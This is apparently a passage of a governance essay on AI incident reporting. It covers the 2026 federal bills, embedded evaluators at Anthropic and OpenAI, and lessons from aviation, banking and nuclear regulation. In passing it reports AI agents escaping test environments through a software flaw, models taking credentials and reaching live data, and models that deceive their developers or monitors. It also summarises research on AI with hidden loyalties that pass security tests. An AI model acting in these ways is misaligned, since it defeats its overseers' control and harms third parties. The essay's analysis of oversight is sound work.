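The current federal proposals grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override three state frontier laws. However, the draft's reporting rules were broader than those laws in one respect. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, although it left out models that deceive their developers. The summer's break-ins would have been more likely to count as incidents under that definition.

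In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on the draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It called for independent audits, risk assessments and incident reports, with duties that grew with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also have taken precedence over new state laws on incident reporting, as the Foundation for American Innovation explained. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

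*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from two Democrats and a Republican. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The bills differ over who would examine the models. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. That would bring American oversight of AI closer to the NRC's use of resident inspectors. It would also cover the period in which the summer's break-ins occurred, since several of the models involved had not yet been generally released. MONITOR would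 require government approval for each release, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalising the Trump administration's current approach. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards.

As described, the bills rely more on testing models than on collecting incident reports. Testing can reveal a danger before it harms anyone, but it can also cause incidents, as it did in all of Anthropic's cases and in the British one. A federal evaluation regime would therefore need a rule for reporting accidents that happen during evaluations. The SAFE AI Act would also help by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would give victims a reason to find out what happened.

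Congress is unlikely to settle this quickly. Even if it passed the SAFE AI Act, most of the measures would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. A federal reporting law could change who receives reports in California without repealing SB 53, because the state may let developers comply by following an equivalent federal rule, which would not have to require reports to the state.

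### Evaluators inside the companies

The companies have also made their own arrangements. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Its post, *An update on independent evaluators*, compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

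METR's staff are present at Anthropic daily, as examiners are at a bank, but they lack examiners' authority. They are there because Anthropic agreed to have them, whereas a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave, and the examiners work for an agency that can close the bank.

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as embedded assessors, meaning outside evaluators with continuing access. OpenAI said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

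| Arrangement | Who examines the company | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Evaluate models, with a government power to block them | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Evaluate models before the government approves a release | Not yet law |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Test models before internal or external use, with a government power to block release | Most measures start after 18 months |
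| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff | Work with employee-like access and publish without a veto | Narrow redactions |
| Assessors at OpenAI | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire | Publish independently | Agreed scope, redactions, requests for delay |

Limits on an investigation's scope may matter more than redactions. OpenAI had already let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack, and most of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from their report. But OpenAI confined them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected something irregular in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised the report but said that it hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures.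 Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but they can't tell which questions the investigators agreed not to ask unless the investigators disclose the agreement, as METR and Redwood did.

Embedded assessors can see things that no reporting law yet requires companies to disclose, including tests that go wrong without injuring anyone. But officials learn of the assessors' findings mainly through publication, and the companies choose which assessors to admit. The White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

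## Which design features carry over to frontier AI

California's reporting law was in force when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test in 2026, but the company filed no report under it. Older regimes suggest nine repairs. The evidence comes from six failures: Southwest's missed inspections, Boeing's 737 MAX, IndyMac's false date, Washington Mutual and the other firms that chose their supervisor, and TEPCO's hidden cracks and tsunami estimates. It also comes from two systems that did better, NASA's confidential reports and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) notifications and resident inspectors.

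| Feature | Where its absence mattered | Has it worked? | Do AI arrangements have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second receiver with access to raw records | Washington Mutual, whose supervisor kept loan files from the deposit insurer; Boeing, which kept a failed simulator test to itself | Yes. An auditor's workpaper exposed IndyMac's date once inspectors general had it | Partly. California's attorney general can subpoena records, and METR works inside Anthropic by consent |
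| More than one official to accept a report | Southwest in 2007, where one inspector accepted the disclosure | Barely. The FAA added a manager's review, but by 2018 the leniency came from higher up | California's law requires a review but does not specify by whom |
| Immunity only after a verified fix | Southwest, where the FAA closed the file without checking | Unproven. In 2014, 42 of 110 sampled disclosures lacked evidence of a working fix | California offers no immunity |
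| Informants' identities kept from the company | TEPCO's cracks, where the ministry sent the company a signed letter | Yes. The FAA knew of no breach at NASA by 2021 | Partly. California and the EU take confidential reports |
| Regulation separated from promotion | TEPCO's cracks and tsunami estimates, where one ministry did both jobs | Partly. Japan's new regulator acted on the Hamaoka tip, but the NRC let Davis-Besse run late | In California, yes. The federal bills would use the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry |
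| Funding that companies cannot withdraw by switching regulator | Washington Mutual and Countrywide, whose fees followed their charters; Bear Stearns could leave its programme at will | Little tested. The 2010 law restricts switching only by banks already in formal trouble | Developers cannot swap one state's office for another, but they choose their embedded assessors |
| Rotation and cooling-off periods | Southwest, which hired an FAA inspector within two weeks of his leaving | Doubtful. The NRC's seven-year limit did not help it see the damage at Davis-Besse | Not in California's law |
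| Publication by default | Tsunami estimates, where the regulator told the public nothing about its 2006 findings | Yes. The NRC posts most notifications within a working day or so | For large developers' safety frameworks, not for incidents |
| An outside auditor of the regulator | Tsunami estimates, where Japan had none until parliament created a commission | Yes. Inspectors general exposed the handling of Southwest and IndyMac | Partly. An Assembly committee has questioned California's receiving office |

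The evidence is strongest for features that put a record beyond the control of the regulator's managers. The accountant's workpaper did this unintentionally, while NASA's system and the NRC's website were designed to. An extra signature inside the agency achieved much less, because the second official usually answered to the same superiors as the first. Counting features can be misleading, since the NRC had most of them and still let the Davis-Besse reactor run past a safety deadline.

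### Seven choices in designing a system

Most of the nine features concern the receiver. Wei and Heim describe the whole design of a reporting system in seven dimensions. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) fits their framework as follows:

| Dimension | Options | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or accountability for harm | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims or third parties, to companies, independent bodies or governments | Developers must report, and the public may, to the emergency services office |
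| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and security |
| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Harm events, plus a model's deception of its developer |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, with names removed from a yearly summary |
| Action afterwards | Sharing information, disclosing it, auditing or regulating | Sharing among officials |

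The levels of risk form a sequence. A hazard is a flaw in a system, such as a model's willingness to harm outsiders to finish a task. It becomes a situation when something exposes it to the world, such as a misconfigured test that gives the model internet access. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, and a harm event is one that did. By this definition, Anthropic's break-ins were already harm events, because the models took credentials and reached live data. SB 53 does not cover most harm events unless someone dies or is injured.

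California's choice of who receives the reports is also unusual. In the industries that Wei and Heim studied, regulators usually run compulsory reporting systems, and agencies without power to punish run voluntary ones. The second arrangement earns more trust and avoids a bad incentive, because a regulator may prefer not to ask for reports that could damage its reputation. California has made reporting compulsory but sends the reports to an office that, unlike the NRC, cannot inspect anyone. Because developers must report and the attorney general can sue them, they get little of the reassurance that NASA gives pilots.

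The wording of a reporting duty matters as much as who receives the reports. Some American states once exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, so companies did not report these thefts even when the thief had also taken the decryption key. In states that closed the gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite. Wei and Heim also describe how car makers took advantage of a vague federal rule about documents on safety defects. The companies denied that defects existed and gave investigators confusing answers. In one case, a manufacturer later recalled cars for the fault the investigators had identified. SB 53's clause on deception leaves the same kind of room for argument.

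Existing duties in other sectors will not fill the gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that AI rules with triggers borrowed from telecommunications or finance miss failures of the general-purpose model itself. It also describes a weakness in the European duty called detection asymmetry, in which developers are the ones who both see safety problems and decide whether to escalate them. Southwest was in the same position, but the law at least defined a missed inspection.

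### Few companies, fast models and no settled standard

Frontier AI developers are easier to inspect because there are only a handful of them. The NRC keeps at least two inspectors at each of dozens of plants, so a government could afford the same for five or six companies. Ball (2025) similarly argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the state can use the law to keep track of so few firms without a huge increase in its capacity.

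The same small number makes informants easier to identify. Perhaps ten people at a company know about a particular failed test, so managers can infer from any precise question by an official that one of them has talked. TEPCO had such a clue the day after Kei Sugaoka's letter arrived, months before the ministry sent his name. Whoever receives a report therefore needs a routine reason to ask questions, as well as keeping the informant's name out of them. The NRC has such a reason because it checks most complaints through its ordinary inspections. Protection for informants carries over to AI only if someone regularly looks at records, whether or not anyone has complained.

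Concentration also makes it riskier for an overseer to rely on fees from the companies it oversees. An overseer with five clients paying equal fees would depend on each for a fifth of its income, a larger share than Washington Mutual supplied to its supervisor.

Fixes to AI models can be harder to verify than fixes in aviation, partly because the models change quickly. At Southwest, an inspector could have verified the fix by looking up when mechanics had inspected each aircraft. A tester can check part of Anthropic's problem just as easily, by confirming that a test environment no longer reaches the internet. It is much harder to check whether the models still explain away evidence that their targets are real. Wei and Heim note that companies can often patch security holes, whereas AI safety failures are probabilistic and difficult to fix in the model itself. Anthropic may also replace the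 model before anyone finishes checking.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. Immunity could work the same way. A developer would keep it while its stated fix remained in place and lose it if a new model brought the fault back.

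Their proposal also defines four levels of assurance that an outside auditor could give. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and they could rule out significant deception only at the highest level. The proposal recommends the lowest level as a starting point for frontier AI and the next one up as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. An auditor working at today's level could miss the AI equivalent of Hamaoka's discarded simulations.

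Southwest and IndyMac both had to meet numerical rules, but frontier AI has no settled standard. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that when a technology has no mature standard, industry practice becomes the baseline. They take the idea of normalised deviance from research on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rocket's seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable.

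This weakens any feature that depends on proving a violation, but hardly affects a list of reportable events. A nuclear operator must currently telephone the NRC when emergency cooling water enters the reactor, whether or not anyone broke a rule. A developer could likewise be required to report any model that leaves its test environment or enters a system without the owner's permission. The list must be short, because a receiver that gets thousands of trivial notices will stop reading them.

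Two other standards are available in the meantime. One is a developer's own published framework, and a watchdog has already accused OpenAI of breaking the commitments in its framework. The other could come from the courts. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost.

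**Scarce expertise.** Only a few groups outside the AI companies can evaluate frontier systems. METR and Redwood Research worked out what OpenAI's agents had done, but only because OpenAI gave them access. Barkett and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that the knowledge needed for such evaluation accumulates where companies build the systems "and nowhere else". Staff from three of OpenAI's four embedded assessors co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, so some of the people proposing rules for auditors would be subject to them.

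Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. In a field this small, a long ban on working anywhere in the industry could leave a public office with nobody to hire. A ban on dealing with one's former employer would limit hiring less and would have covered the inspector who joined Southwest. Rotation is the weakest candidate of the nine. The FAA's Southwest office lost its knowledge of past reports through frequent staff changes, and an inspector of AI companies would need months to learn how each one keeps its records.

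**Security.** Some reports will describe unrepaired software flaws, and publishing them immediately would help attackers. Wei and Heim distinguish information about security weaknesses, which can be dangerous to share, from information about safety hazards, which others need in order to learn. One report may contain both, as OpenAI's would have, because its agents used an unknown flaw to get out.

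A government can disclose that it received a report without revealing the flaw. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) tests a government's system partly by whether officials have published records of how they received and handled particular incidents since 2024. A public log could give the date, the company, the type of event and what the office did, and add the technical details once someone had fixed the flaw. The NRC already leaves security information out of the notifications it posts. Publication would still be the default, although a government could abuse the exception for sensitive details to hide an incident.

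### Learning from small accidents

Most of aviation's safety lessons come from events that hurt nobody. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and an estimate that near misses can outnumber harmful events by up to 300 to one. They note that near misses would be as useful in AI only if AI incidents followed similar proportions.

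These design features may not carry over to frontier AI. The United crew descended too early towards Dulles, as the TWA crew later did before its crash, but nobody yet knows which small AI failures are early signs of a large one. AI developers also release new models every few months, whereas the 737s that Southwest flew in 2007 were much the same aircraft a year later. And a model that had learned to deceive its monitors would produce fewer visible near misses as it became more dangerous.

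Pilots' willingness to write to NASA may also be hard to reproduce. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation system, with NASA again receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that such a system would do better in AI. Developers compete closely and guard technical information, AI companies have almost no unions to act as partners, and harm from general-purpose models can appear in any industry. A collaborative system like the FAA's could also create a risk of capture.

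AI has one advantage over aviation, which is that the raw record already exists. Nobody can replay every landing at Dulles, but Anthropic could search its transcripts for break-ins once OpenAI had disclosed its own. Learning from statistics on thousands of similar events is weaker in AI, but the older kind of learning, in which one company's incident prompts the others to check for the same problem, still works. It would work better if an office passed the warning on.

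If regulators require companies to report near misses, they need to treat those reports leniently, or companies will not look hard for them. The survey of twenty jurisdictions describes two Indian proposals that separate reporting from punishment. One would let organisations report to a national AI incident database without fear of a penalty, and the other asks financial supervisors to be tolerant of companies that disclose promptly and in good faith. Leniency should not extend to a company that keeps doing what it reported, a limit the FAA ignored at Southwest.

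Independent databases could help check whether companies report honestly. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends that governments support collections such as the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile mostly from public sources, and compare them with companies' own reports. The comparison would catch harm to the public, but it would have missed all four of Anthropic's break-ins, since the first organisations the company contacted had not noticed anything.

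### When the government wants what the developer is building

Officials in the older cases were lenient with companies because they feared embarrassment, shared the companies' beliefs or wanted to keep them in business. Their governments had no use for a cracked fuselage or a false capital ratio. Japan came closest to an exception, since its trade ministry wanted reactors to run. With frontier AI, a government may want the dangerous capability itself, for instance to find flaws in a rival's software or to do work that now needs the consent of soldiers and officials.

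*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out the extreme version. People who want to seize a state have always needed the cooperation of many others, who could refuse. The paper argues that advanced AI could remove this check. Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build systems with hidden loyalties that would pass security tests and act on those loyalties later. Or a few people in a company or government could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in hacking, weapons design and planning.

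They recommend audits for hidden loyalties, rules on how governments use AI, access to the strongest systems for several independent parties, and closer government oversight of AI projects. Their argument concerns systems more capable and more widely deployed than today's, and there is no past case to support it. But a reporting regime can fail in a much milder version of their scenario, in which officials simply prefer that nobody else hear about a capability or an accident.

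Closer oversight helps if the danger comes from the head of a company, because the government learns something the company was hiding. But reporting to the government may make things worse if the danger comes from its head. Suppose a developer tells a federal office that its new model can break into almost any hospital or power company. The office's superiors want the model for intelligence work and classify the report. A second agency has the legal right to see the file, but it is not an independent check, because its director serves the same president, who can dismiss the director for objecting.

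The deposit insurer was a useful check on the Office of Thrift Supervision because it would have to pay if a bank failed, which gave it different incentives. Inspectors general also work inside the executive, and they investigated Southwest and IndyMac well. But no president had much to lose from those findings, so the cases don't show whether an inspector general could resist a president. Since 2025 President Trump has removed a commissioner of the NRC and the vice chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, two bodies that Congress designed to be independent.

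Later officials may not share the aims of those who wrote the rules. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) sets out a formal model in which a government designs oversight institutions and a successor inherits them, and may undermine them openly or covertly. The model implies that the stable rules and regular records that let outsiders check officials also let a later government study the limits of those checks. There is already an open example in the United States, where a 2023 executive order made companies share safety test results with the government and the next president revoked it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) calls that order the only binding federal regulation aimed at frontier development. It also expects that the government may seek greater control of AI development as it recognises the national security stakes.

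Technical controls do not solve the problem either. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting deployed AI systems. Fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already run, but Ansari judges none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the system itself.

The other branches of government and the press therefore matter more for AI than they did for banks or aircraft, but their record in the older cases is mixed.

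Legislatures were the most effective, because the House committee that investigated the 737 MAX and the commission created by Japan's parliament could both obtain internal records. Both inquiries began only after people had died or lost their homes. Congress had also widened Boeing's authority to certify its own aircraft, so a legislature can be as willing as the executive to let a company oversee itself.

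Court cases brought out evidence more often than they provided remedies. The challenge to the government's deal with Boeing and the evacuees' suit against the Japanese state both failed, but the trial of TEPCO's executives put the engineers' evidence on the public record. Court cases are also slow, and they can't start without someone who has a claim and some evidence.

Journalists mostly built on what insiders, auditors and committees had found. They still mattered because they could publish without an official's permission. The Japan Times reported that the ministry had passed on an informant's name. Classification would threaten this channel, because an employee who took secret information to a newspaper could go to prison.

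The most practical second receiver for an American developer's reports may already exist in California, New York or the EU, none of which answers to the president. They have interests of their own and limited access to classified information, but they are unlikely all to want the same thing as the White House at once. This is an argument against a federal law that replaces state reporting, even one with stricter standards. If California uses its power to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, it should insist on a copy of each report.

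### Whether the comparisons mislead

Most published comparisons between AI and nuclear technology concern weapons, and many critics reject them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and collects the objections. The critics say that a weapon has a narrow purpose while AI has countless uses, that software is harder to detect than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without being close. It can supply concepts, widen the range of policies people consider, and show what not to do, sometimes because of the differences between the two technologies.

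That defence suits some of the nine features better than others. Fukushima can show that a regulator may stop asking hard questions when it sits inside a ministry that promotes the industry. That lesson is about officials, so it can apply to AI even if a reactor is nothing like a language model. The seven-year limit for resident inspectors and the eight-hour deadline were fitted to how power plants work, so copying the numbers would be a mistake. Kierans and colleagues describe a similar division among specialists. Some would apply the controls of safety-critical industries to AI with minor adjustments. Others find that aviation's methods of analysing hazards work on AI but need continuous monitoring added. A third group, which Kierans and colleagues support, would match each tool to the type of harm it handles best. Kierans and colleagues also quote research on Japan's nuclear governance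 before 2011, which found a "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'". TEPCO's managers did something similar when they set aside the 15.7-metre estimate, and an AI company could do the same however different its technology.

Another objection is that any regulation may end up serving the largest companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers hurrying to protect the public from AI may expose it to capture. It considers capture more likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Ball adds that a threshold set at today's frontier will in time cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

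The risk that established companies will use regulation to keep out rivals depends on what the law requires. Stigler thought keeping out rivals was worth more to an industry than cash. A duty to report incidents does little to keep them out, since a small firm with no incidents has nothing to file. Requiring approval before each release, as one of the federal bills proposes, is closer to the airline licences in Stigler's example. Audits fall somewhere between, because a large company can spread their cost over more revenue. California already exempts smaller developers from its heavier duties. Ball also concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors.

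Ball argues mainly against a single government regulator. He expects that companies would know more than the regulator, and that it would tend to defer to them. Lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies could lobby it to slow down products that compete with them. Congress might underfund it, as Ball says it has done to the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. Developers would also hesitate to share sensitive information with an office that might use it against them. This last objection has the best historical support, because pilots distrusted the FAA's reporting programme but accepted much the same terms from NASA.

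Ball instead proposes that the government authorise several private overseers. A developer that joined one and met its standards would gain protection from lawsuits over what users did with its models. The overseers would compete on cost, methods and technical standards. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but the idea still resembles the choice of charters that let Countrywide pick its supervisor. Competition would be safer if a developer could not change overseers while a finding against it was unresolved. Brundage and colleagues, including Ball, also suggest standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. They model the non-profit on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

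### What failed cases cannot show

Investigators wrote about Southwest, IndyMac and Fukushima because something went wrong there. They don't write long reports on offices where nothing went wrong, so the features missing in these three cases may also have been missing from hundreds of offices that never failed. By 2014 nearly all large American carriers had used the disclosure programme that went wrong at Southwest, and most of their reports may have been honest and well handled.

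Studying only strong regimes can also bias the lessons. Wei and Heim chose industries with robust reporting regimes, so their review can show what such regimes have in common but not whether weak regimes share those features. Barkett and colleagues chose *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because the records were so extensive, and they say the cases show how organisations drift, not how often drift ends in disaster. Hatz's review adds that we cannot observe what would have happened if someone had chosen differently.

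Comparisons that vary one thing at a time are rarer and more informative. The 1976 move of aviation incident reporting from the FAA to NASA comes close, though the same design worked poorly for railroads, which shows how much the results depended on the industry. American states adopted data-breach reporting laws at different times, and the study that Wei and Heim cite found that mandatory reporting to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%.

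The best evidence on auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory had hired and paid its own pollution auditor. For a randomly chosen group of plants, Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had others repeat some of the measurements (*Truth-telling by third-party auditors*, 2013). Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once and involved factory pollution, not software, but it is still stronger evidence than bank failures for paying auditors from a source the company does not control.

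From January 2027, the same few AI developers will report incidents to California, New York and the EU under different deadlines and definitions. If they report an incident to one office but not another, comparing the offices' lists will show what a definition or deadline leaves out. The reports are confidential, so only the three offices can make that comparison, and they would have to agree to share their lists.
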